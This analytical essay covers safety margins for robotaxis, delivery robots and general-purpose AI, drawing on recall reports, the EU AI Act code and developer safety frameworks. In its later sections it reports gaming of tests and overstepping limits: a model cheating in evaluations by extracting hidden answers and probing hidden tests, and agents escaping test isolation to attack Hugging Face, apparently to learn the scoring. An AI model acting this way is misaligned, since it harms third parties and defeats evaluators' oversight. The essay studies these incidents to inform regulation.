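American recall reports include an estimate of what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect. Waymo's estimate was 100% in its May 2025 report, which covered 1,212 vehicles (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, 2025). It was also 100% in its reports of December 2025, May 2026 and July 2026, by which time the number of vehicles had risen to 3,871.

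When every vehicle has the same defect, each fails only when it meets the conditions that trigger it, so they need not all fail at the same moment. The July recall concerned cars that drove into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five such events in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Human drivers also misread traffic cones, but because they judge independently, seven of them are less likely to make the same mistake on the same day.

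Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can correct every vehicle after a single warning. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted where and when its cars could drive, and the resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Replacing worn brake pads on that many cars would have taken months. Fast correction helps most when the first incident is mild, as it was here, and doesn't help when the first incident is the whole fleet stopping.

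One remedy is to run different software in different parts of the fleet. If four versions each ran on 2,500 vehicles, with the same rate of shared failure per version, an incident would occur about every 29 years instead of every 114, but it would stop only a quarter of the fleet. The average number of vehicle failures would stay the same. However, each version would accumulate test miles a quarter as fast, and separately written programs can still fail together, as Butler and Finelli warned.

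A city could also limit how many vehicles in one district may depend on the same software and servers. If its police and tow trucks can clear 50 stalled cars in an hour, it might allow 50. This limit would be a class-level margin for a fleet because it depends on how much harm a joint failure would do, not how often one occurs. Even a low average failure rate doesn't give the city this protection, because many cars could still stall at once. The limit would be expensive for a company like Waymo, which had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time of the power cut.

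### Products that stop just short of a boundary

A boundary between classes gives designers a reason to stay just below it. The Chinese maker DJI sells several drones that weigh 249 grams, one gram under a boundary in SORA and many national rules. This is mostly good, since a lighter drone does less damage when it falls.

A designer can take a product out of the class without making it safer. The hypothetical city rule requires robots to keep two metres away from pedestrians if they weigh more than 40 kg and can travel faster than 8 km/h. It covers a 41 kg robot with a top speed of 9 km/h. If the designer trims two kilograms and raises the top speed to 20 km/h, the rule no longer applies, although the robot can now hit a pedestrian with almost five times as much energy. Real limits have similar gaps. For example, the District of Columbia's 50-pound limit excludes cargo, so a robot just under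 the limit can weigh considerably more when loaded.

Regulators can close some of these gaps by measuring the product in its most dangerous permitted state, fully loaded and at the highest speed its design allows. They can also put a robot in the higher class if either its weight or its speed is over the limit, much as SORA uses the first column that fits both a drone's size and its speed.

Setting the distance by a formula removes the boundary. Suppose the required distance is the stopping distance from top speed, with a response time of half a second and braking at 3 m/s². The slower robot must then keep 2.3 metres away and the faster one 7.9 metres. Lowering the top speed from 20 to 19.9 km/h reduces the required distance by only about six centimetres, so designers have little reason to aim for a particular top speed. However, a passer-by can no longer check the distance without knowing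 the robot's top speed, though the city could require makers to print the distance on the robot.

None of this helps if the formula leaves out the feature that causes the harm. Developers can also redesign around features other than weight and speed, such as the computing power used to train a general-purpose model.

### Updates under an unchanged label

A product can also become more dangerous without crossing any boundary. In the example at the start of this section, a margin of 2.43 metres covered 99.9% of the robots. Suppose an update makes every robot react half a second later at a speed of 2 m/s. Each then needs one metre more, so the same margin covers only about 40% of them, even though their weight, top speed and class have not changed. An update to shared software can change a whole class overnight, whereas mechanical products become less alike as they age, and an inspector may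 notice the worst ones first.

Waymo's recall over school buses involved a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature caused no trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, classified themselves as blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. All 3,067 affected vehicles ran what Waymo called its fifth-generation system before and after the change.

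The programmers had changed the prediction method and left the school bus rule as it was, so a reviewer who checked only for edits to that rule would have found no change. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

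The repair may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

A regulator can respond by approving each software version instead of each vehicle model. Each new version would have to pass a fixed set of tests, which would include a stopped school bus once someone had identified that situation as a risk. Makers would also report miles and incidents separately for each version. This is stricter than the EU AI Act, under which a planned update may need no new assessment. It would also slow repairs, so the regulator would need to exempt urgent safety corrections and review them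 afterward.

Another option is a temporary margin, where vehicles could drive more slowly or avoid certain roads after an update until the new version had built up a record. If 100 vehicles try the update first, each needs only 30 hours without a failure to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 per hour. To rule out one in a million, each would need 30,000 hours, or more than three years. A trial period can therefore catch frequent faults but not the rare ones that matter most in traffic. The school-bus fault, for example, produced no known event before the wide release.

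When a repair fails, the authority can withdraw part of the operating domain. Waymo returned to freeways in June 2026, nine days after it began installing its correction for construction zones. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another active construction zone, and six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban protected construction workers while Waymo looked for a better repair, and the department did not have to estimate how often the cars would repeat the mistake.

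## Can margins be set for general-purpose AI, where there is no distance to measure?

A delivery robot can keep two metres away from a pedestrian, but a general-purpose AI model has no position to measure from. It can write a letter, debug a program or help plan a cyberattack, and the people it puts at risk may never interact with it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients are third parties even if they have never heard of the model.

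The nearest equivalent of distance is the gap between the capability that testers find in a model and the level of capability that someone has judged dangerous. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, expresses capability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose a regulator considers models dangerous from a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work. A model with a horizon of 20 hours then has a safety margin of 140 hours and a safety factor of 8. (The 160 hours is an invented figure, which the examples below use again.)

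This gap is much less well defined than a distance. A robot does harm at zero metres, but nobody knows at how many hours a model becomes dangerous, because that depends on who uses it and how well their targets defend themselves. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an "(imperfect) proxy for risk". The other end of the gap also moves, because the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, prompting and the tools that people connect to them (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). A model can therefore move closer to the dangerous level after testing, even if the model itself has not changed.

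### A class defined by computing power

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The model's provider then has extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this class.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations and falls just outside the class. With 120 billion parameters and the same training text, it would need about 1.1 × 10^25 and fall inside.

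Like a robot's weight, this number is available before anyone has tested for danger, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. It determines only which duties apply, not what the margin should be. It is harder for outsiders to check than a robot's weight, because they have to rely on the developer's records.

The threshold may also become a poor guide to danger. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy of the rules, they warn that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced. They want the European Commission to raise the threshold, consider capabilities as well, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.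 Raman and colleagues note that intolerable risks do not necessarily require large training runs, so the threshold could also miss dangerous models. Moving it in either direction would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

### What does the EU code say about margins?

Companies can show that they meet their duties for systemic-risk models by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. CSET reports that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic expressed support for it, while Meta said it would not sign. The Act applies to all of them whether or not they sign. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

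Measure 4.1 of the code requires each company to decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, it must define *systemic risk tiers*, which are levels of risk described mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. A company may use other criteria for some risks, but tiers are compulsory for four:

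- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

When it applies the tiers, the company must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin has to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three things:

- the sources of risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
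- the assessment itself, for example if testers failed to bring out everything the model can do;
- the safeguards, for example if someone circumvents them or switches them off.

The code does not specify the margin's size or unit. METR's template for companies' safety frameworks also refers to "appropriate safety margins".

A company could supply the numbers itself, using a separate factor for each source of uncertainty, as structural engineers do. Suppose it believes that better prompting could raise a model's time horizon by half, a factor of 1.5. It also expects horizons to double every four months, and it must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. Six months of growth is a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Multiplying the two factors gives about 4.2, so to stay below 160 hours the company should act once it measures a horizon of 160/4.2, or about 38 hours.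 If horizons double every three months instead, the limit drops to about 27 hours.

The third allowance doesn't fit this calculation, because weak safeguards change how much harm a capability does, not how large the capability is. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests may stop almost none once someone has published a way around it, so no single factor covers both situations.

Although the code sets no number, Measure 4.2 allows a company to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, and requires it to act if it can foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. CSET points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, but that fixing it beforehand prevents them from adjusting it just before a release. The code weakens that protection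 by letting companies update their frameworks if they record and explain the change.

### What have developers done?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once had a numerical margin. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) expressed the margin in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the warning signs in these tests so that the dangerous capabilities would appear only after a further sixfold increase.

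A model that narrowly missed the warning signs could grow fourfold before its next test, which still left a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, in reserve. This was close to a class-level margin, since the multiple was the same for every model. But nobody could verify the sixfold gap before a model had crossed it, so Anthropic had to set the warning signs by predicting how capability would grow with computing power.

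The 2026 versions of the policy rely on argument instead. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that its models are safe enough. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the April 2026 version does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A developer should instead make "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. Anthropic has said that its upper threshold, read literally, would already cover many models, and that it will probably revise the wording. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards are inadequate.

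An argument can include evidence that a multiple of computing power leaves out, and outsiders can examine the argument. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. But a developer can't use an argument to know in advance when to stop.

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

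OpenAI sometimes assigns a capability level without proof that the model has reached it. It said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, but treated the model as High as a precaution. It did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. This policy works as a margin because safeguards start when OpenAI can no longer rule a capability out, which should happen before it can prove the capability is there. The size of the margin depends on how much evidence OpenAI requires to rule a capability out.

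GPT-6 Astra moved through these stages quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The precaution therefore brought the stricter controls forward by 25 days. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and it limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

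Critical is the top tier of OpenAI's scale. The EU code requires a company to always have a tier that its model has not reached, so a signatory whose model reached the top tier would have to define a new one above it. This rule keeps the scale useful for the next model, but it also means that the highest tier is not a limit that models must stay below.

### Where should the line be?

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want developers to act on a "substantial" increase in risk instead of waiting for a "severe" one. They define "substantial" as greater than detectable. Their reasons are that risk estimates are uncertain, tests may not reveal a model's full capabilities, and users can bypass or remove nearly all current safeguards. They therefore recommend measuring a model against some thresholds as if it had no safeguards.

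They are particularly cautious about *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, because the developer cannot withdraw them after release. For these models they suggest a threshold such as halfway to the level of a human expert. This is one of the few proposals to specify the size of the margin, but it still needs a scale. Suppose experts score 80% on a test of laboratory skills and novices with an internet connection score 30%. Half of the expert's score is 40%, while the midpoint between novice and expert is 55%. A model that scores 50% would exceed the first threshold but not the second.

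Raman and colleagues also warn against judging each model only by how much risk it adds to the models already available. If each release is allowed to add 10%, ten successive releases can multiply the risk by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, even though each one passed. Using a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with a search engine, avoids this.

Anterola and colleagues start from the harm itself. For each type of attack, they calculate

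expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They do this with and without AI, add up the differences, and multiply the total by a factor for how easily attackers can access the model. Suppose criminals attempt one type of fraud 1,000 times a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage, for a total of $200 million. If a public model raises this to 1,500 attempts and a 15% success rate, the damage is $450 million, so the model adds $250 million. Restricting access to a tenth of the public level reduces the added damage to $25 million.

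They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. They compare this with the $1 billion figure that Californian law uses to define a catastrophic risk. To keep the added harm below that figure, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

This approach gives the margin a unit. If a developer cut access to 1%, the expected harm would be $0.68 billion, a safety factor of about 1.5. But all the dollar figures scale with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and the 90% confidence interval for that estimate runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the top of the range, the same developer's expected harm would exceed the limit by more than a third. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the factors for access are their own assumptions,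 and that the legal figure refers to a single incident, whereas their total consists mostly of many small crimes. Their firmest conclusion is that public access to such a model would result in more than $1 billion of expected harm across the whole range. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

The proposed minimum threshold for cyber capability is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on the dollar estimates. Extra safeguards would become compulsory once a model can complete all 32 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens.

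| Model | Released | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but its policy did not make any depend on the result. A shared threshold would have covered both models. OpenAI's precautionary classification was stricter than that, since two months earlier it had covered GPT-5.3-Codex, which completed no attacks.

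The statistical rule for this threshold favours the developer. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, to keep one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success in ten runs is enough, because it puts the lower end at 0.25%. A greater problem is that a model capable of the attack can fail every run by chance. A model that completes the attack one time in five has an 11% chance of failing all ten runs.

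Raman and colleagues suggest comparing the upper end of the interval with the threshold, which puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer. After ten failures in ten runs, the completion rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. To show a rate below 5%, a developer would need 59 failures in a row. That many runs is feasible here, unlike the tests for very rare failures in vehicles. The result would still apply only to the chosen token budget, because success rates were still rising at 100 million tokens, the largest budget tested.

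### One model, three measurements

A margin is useful only if it is larger than the error in measuring the capability. In June 2026 METR got three very different estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

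| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

With the invented danger level of 160 hours and the 38-hour limit calculated earlier, the first result is acceptable, the second requires action, and the third is well past the danger level. If the company used the upper end of the interval, as Raman and colleagues suggest, even the first result would be slightly too high.

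None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, when it may not have tried. Counting it as success credits the model with software skills it did not show, although finding a way into hidden files is a worrying cybersecurity skill. Leaving the cases out removes much of the evidence about long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

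METR does not regard any of these numbers as robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond others of its time and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The judgement is reasonable, but it was no longer based on the measured gap. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its post. It says that it changed no conclusions because of this, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

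An earlier METR evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, used a margin of time. METR extrapolated the time horizon six months ahead at an aggressive growth rate and found that further development would still pose low risk if trends held. Such a margin has a clear unit and shows a company when to test again, but it doesn't cover a sudden break in the trend, which METR could not rule out.

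Good behaviour in tests may also become harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehave much less, they may be safer, or they may be better at avoiding detection. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now also asks for other evidence, including on whether a developer's AI agents could do serious harm without being caught.

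### Harm during a test

Testing can harm third parties. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face was not part of the evaluation and had not agreed to the risk. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Its investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. If so, they caused the harm while trying to cheat on the evaluation, and such cheating also makes capabilities hard to measure.

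The incident shows that a margin based on a test result does not protect outsiders during the test itself. Testers have to let a model attempt a cyberattack to find out whether it can carry one out, so outsiders need protection before the result is known. A class-level rule suits this situation well because it does not need a capability score. An authority could require every cyber evaluation of a systemic-risk model to run on equipment with no route to outside networks, regardless of how the model's predecessors performed. Someone would have to check the isolation independently, since OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated.

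### Is a margin without a unit only a word?

An engineer might say that the EU code's safety margin is not a margin, because it only has to be "appropriate". If a bridge code had the same rule, two builders could use the same beam for the same load, one with a factor of 3 and the other with 1.01, and both could claim to comply. Similarly, a company could choose the most convenient of the three results for GPT-5.6 Sol. On this view, the word "margin" suggests an engineering rigor that the code does not require.

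Ordered tiers can force earlier action even if nobody knows the distance between them. Suppose a company's first tier is a model that helps with single steps of an attack, its second is a model that completes an attack on a weakly defended network, and its third is a model that completes one on a strongly defended network. If only the third would be intolerable, requiring tier-three safeguards to be ready when a model reaches tier two creates a margin. This works as long as models reach the tiers in that order and testers notice when they do.

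OpenAI's experience partly supports the reply. It began treating models as High in cybersecurity about seven months before it classified Astra as Critical, which gave it time to build safeguards. But the Hugging Face intrusion happened during those seven months, before OpenAI had classified any model as Critical. Either a model below Critical could harm an outsider, or a model had reached Critical capability before OpenAI classified it that way. In both cases, the reserve was smaller than the order of the tiers suggested.

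The tiers also need to be far enough apart for a test to fall between them. In about two months, Anthropic's models went from no completions in ten runs of the simulated network attack to six. A company that tested every six months could have missed the second tier. The reply therefore works only if someone knows roughly how long models take to get from one tier to the next, which again requires a unit of measurement, in this case months.

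The engineer is right that margins without units cannot be compared across companies, but the requirement is not empty. Before releasing a model, a signatory must report to the EU's AI Office the details of the safety margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The office could ask for those details in a common form, such as the upper end of a confidence interval, the months of progress allowed for and the number of test runs. Even then, a hospital that wants to know how large a margin a developer has kept may not be able to find out, because, as CSET notes, companies have to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions.

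## Who should decide how large a margin third parties are owed?

Measurements can show how many injuries a larger margin prevents and how much time or money it takes, but not how much delay is justified to prevent an injury, or whether one group may be put at risk for another's convenience. Whoever sets the margin also decides how to divide the burden between operators and users, who mostly bear the delay and expense of a larger margin, and bystanders, who bear the injuries from a smaller one.

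Suppose delivery robots in a town of 100,000 people make two million trips of two kilometres each year. At 6 km/h a trip takes 20 minutes, and the robots injure eight pedestrians a year. At 4 km/h a trip takes 30 minutes, and they injure three. The lower speed prevents five injuries a year but adds about 333,000 hours of waiting. If preventing an injury is worth £100,000, preventing five is worth £500,000. A customer waiting at home for dinner might reasonably value an hour of waiting at £1 or £2. At £1 the delay costs £333,000, so the lower speed is better, but at £2 it costs £667,000 and the higher speed is better.

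The next table uses £2 an hour and compares two versions of the town. In one, all residents order equally often and meet the robots equally often. In the other, the robots meet pedestrians only in the 200 metres around a cluster of restaurants, an area that is home to 2,000 people who never order anything.

| Effect of choosing 6 km/h over 4 km/h | Everyone shares the risk | Only the restaurants' neighbours are at risk |
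|---|---|---|
| Total value of time saved | £667,000 | £667,000 |
| Total cost of extra injuries | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| Extra yearly chance of injury for each person at risk | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Time saved by each person at risk | £6.67 | nothing |
| Expected cost of injury to each person at risk | £5 | £250 |

Where everyone shares the risk, each resident has a reason to prefer the faster robots. The neighbours have no such reason, although the totals are the same. Customers could compensate the neighbours fully with a fee of 25p per delivery and still be better off, but the totals are better with the faster robots whether or not they pay it.

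In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) suggests sorting people by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or make the decision. One person can have several of these roles, and the analyst looks for ethically problematic combinations. The neighbours are exposed without benefiting, and if the robot company chooses the speed, it benefits and decides without being exposed.

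### Official limits for the public

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets a stricter limit for people who have a risk imposed on them. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public exposed "in the wider interest of society". HSE considers a risk below one in a million a year broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

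British radiation rules make a similar distinction. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the yearly limit since 2000 has been 20 millisieverts for employees and 1 for the public. The earlier limits were 50 and 5, so the employee limit went from 10 times the public limit to 20 times.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the danger from each rocket launch. Its *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* set looser limits for "neighboring operations personnel". The proposal for these rules, the Federal Register's *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (2019), defined these personnel as members of the public within a launch site or an adjacent one.

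| Limit | Workers or people at the site | Other members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| HSE: risk of death per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| British radiation rules: dose per year | 20 millisieverts | 1 millisievert |
| FAA: individual risk of becoming a casualty, per launch | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| FAA: expected casualties in the whole group, per launch | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

HSE's wording suggests that the difference exists mainly because workers are paid in return for the risk and their safety representatives help manage it, whereas the public may get little benefit and have no say. The FAA's distinction fits this reasoning less well, because people at a launch site probably benefit from the site but may have no say in a neighbour's launch.

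The FAA's individual limit is also less strict than it looks, because it applies to each launch. Someone who lives near a site with 100 launches a year could face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. That matches HSE's limit for the public, although the FAA's figure covers serious injuries as well as deaths.

Suppose one robot injury in 50 is fatal. At 6 km/h, each of the restaurants' neighbours then faces a 1 in 12,500 risk of death a year, just within HSE's limit. If the whole town shares the risk, each person's is 1 in 625,000, close to the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. A limit on individual risk therefore distinguishes two cases with the same totals.

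The FAA also limits the harm that a rocket may do if it fails, however rarely that happens. For each phase of flight, the operator must do one of the following:

- use a system that can abort the flight;
- show that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause at most 0.001 expected casualties in areas the operator doesn't control;
- satisfy the FAA that the rocket has demonstrated enough reliability.

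A new rocket has no record, so its operator needs an abort system or a route where a crash would hit almost nobody. Regulators could treat learned systems the same way, setting a fixed margin for the whole class and exempting systems with a long enough record.

### Adding up costs and benefits

Hansson criticises judging risks by their totals, but he also explains its appeal. Suppose a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With numbers this large, chance variation mostly cancels out, so compulsory seat belts save about 100 people a year, and anyone who rejects the rule has to justify the additional deaths.

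An analyst who compares deaths with costs must put a monetary value on preventing a death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, a figure derived from the appraisal of new roads. HSE stresses that this is not the value society would put on a real person's life, and it considers higher values appropriate for risks that people are particularly averse to.

Hansson objects to adding up risks and benefits across people, because a large enough benefit to some could then justify any risk to someone else. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. If the only competent repairman goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 people nearby has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so about ten of them are likely to die. Sending the repairman would lead to fewer expected deaths, but Hansson argues that a rational person may refuse to send him because it would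 be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

Many people would not accept ten deaths to uphold that refusal. But the objection to putting the repairman at risk largely disappears if he volunteers, which suggests that his consent matters at least as much as the size of his risk. The neighbours in the robot example haven't volunteered, and ignoring their objection would only get the town its dinner faster.

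### Limits on what one person must bear

A strict right not to be put at risk would make ordinary life impossible. Hansson points out that nobody could drive through a town. Requiring everyone's actual consent has the same result, since each resident could veto every car and coal fire. Setting a probability below which the right lapses would solve this problem, but Hansson doubts that a theory of rights can provide one. He cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that such theories set no minimum for harms that are certain, and count even stealing a pin as a violation.

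*Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) gives Hansson's own criterion, that a person's exposure to a risk is acceptable only if it is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Drivers, for example, put each other at risk, and all of them gain from being able to travel. The town where everyone both orders dinner and walks past the robots could pass this test. The exposure of the restaurants' neighbours could pass only if they received something in return, such as compensation or a share in the benefits of risks that fall on other districts.

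The criterion is vague about what counts as the system. A company can justify almost any risk if it can include the whole modern economy, but if it may count only robot deliveries, the neighbours' exposure is unacceptable however small. HSE is also concerned that regulators may end up basing fixed individual limits on unrealistic worst cases and imposing disproportionate costs.

Even so, asking who bears the risk can lead to a better rule. Suppose the robots slow to 4 km/h only in the 200 metres around the restaurants. Each trip then takes one extra minute instead of ten, and the delay costs £67,000 a year. The rule still prevents all five injuries, a benefit valued at £500,000, so its total benefit also exceeds its total cost. Someone who looked only at averages for the town might never have considered this rule.

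Van de Poel lists nine principles of acceptable risk, including Hansson's, and asks what a decision-maker should do when unsure which is right. One proposal is to score each option under every moral theory, weight the scores by one's confidence in each theory, and choose the option with the highest average. Van de Poel rejects this because scores from different theories may not be comparable and because the average gives no moral reason for the decision. He prefers deliberation aimed at a coherent set of judgements. Deliberation is slower and may not end in agreement, but a regulator who has deliberated can explain to the neighbours why their margin is two metres.

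### Making whoever causes harm pay

A city could instead set no margin and make companies pay for the injuries they cause. A company knows its robots better than any regulator. If each injury costs it £100,000, it has a reason to slow them down wherever that is cheaper than paying. The city doesn't have to estimate a failure rate. The money also goes to the people who were hurt, which partly answers the complaint about unfair distribution.

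Letting a company choose the margin and holding it liable for the harm works poorly when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Suppose a company with £10 million in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £1 billion of damage. The expected damage is £1 million a year, but the company expects to pay only £10,000, because it would go bankrupt first. It would lose money by spending £100,000 a year to remove the danger. Compulsory insurance could help, but the insurer would need to know the failure rate, which nobody could measure.

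*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares advanced AI to nuclear power, where the damage from an accident could exceed any industry's ability to pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. This helps victims get paid quickly, but it doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

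Liability also fails when victims cannot prove the cause. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 of them fall ill, five because of the chemical, and nobody can tell which five. If a court requires each patient to show that the chemical more likely than not caused their illness, all 15 lose their cases. Patients whose hospital suffers a cyberattack could have the same difficulty showing that the attacker would have failed without an AI model.

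Even a working liability system needs some idea of how careful a company should have been. American courts often look to customs and standards when they judge negligence, but common practice is not always a defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court still found it negligent not to have one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

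They conclude that voluntary standards, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, can already carry legal force. If a voluntary standard told robots to keep two metres from pedestrians, a company that allowed half a metre would have trouble defending itself after a collision. A company that kept two metres could still lose in court if a cheap sensor would have prevented the injury. Liability can therefore correct a margin that is too small, but only after someone has been hurt.

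### Legislators, committees and developers

American legislators have set weight limits ranging from 50 to 550 pounds for pavement robots. Voters can replace legislators, but limits this far apart are unlikely to be based on the same evidence about injuries.

Committees can examine evidence more closely. In 2001, HSE described how two committees of employers, employees and scientific experts helped to set limits for hazardous substances in workplace air. One assessed the science and recommended a level with minimal risk where it could identify one. For substances without such a level, including many that cause cancer, the other weighed health against the cost and effort of reducing exposure. Public consultation followed. This procedure kept the scientific question mostly separate from the trade-off and included workers. Pedestrians have no union, so a committee on robot distances would need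 to recruit people such as wheelchair users, or manufacturers would dominate it.

Government ministers sometimes decide how large the margin should be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based that limit on the risk from industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements and discussion in Parliament. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, so a city could not simply apply it to a fleet of robots that could all fail at once.

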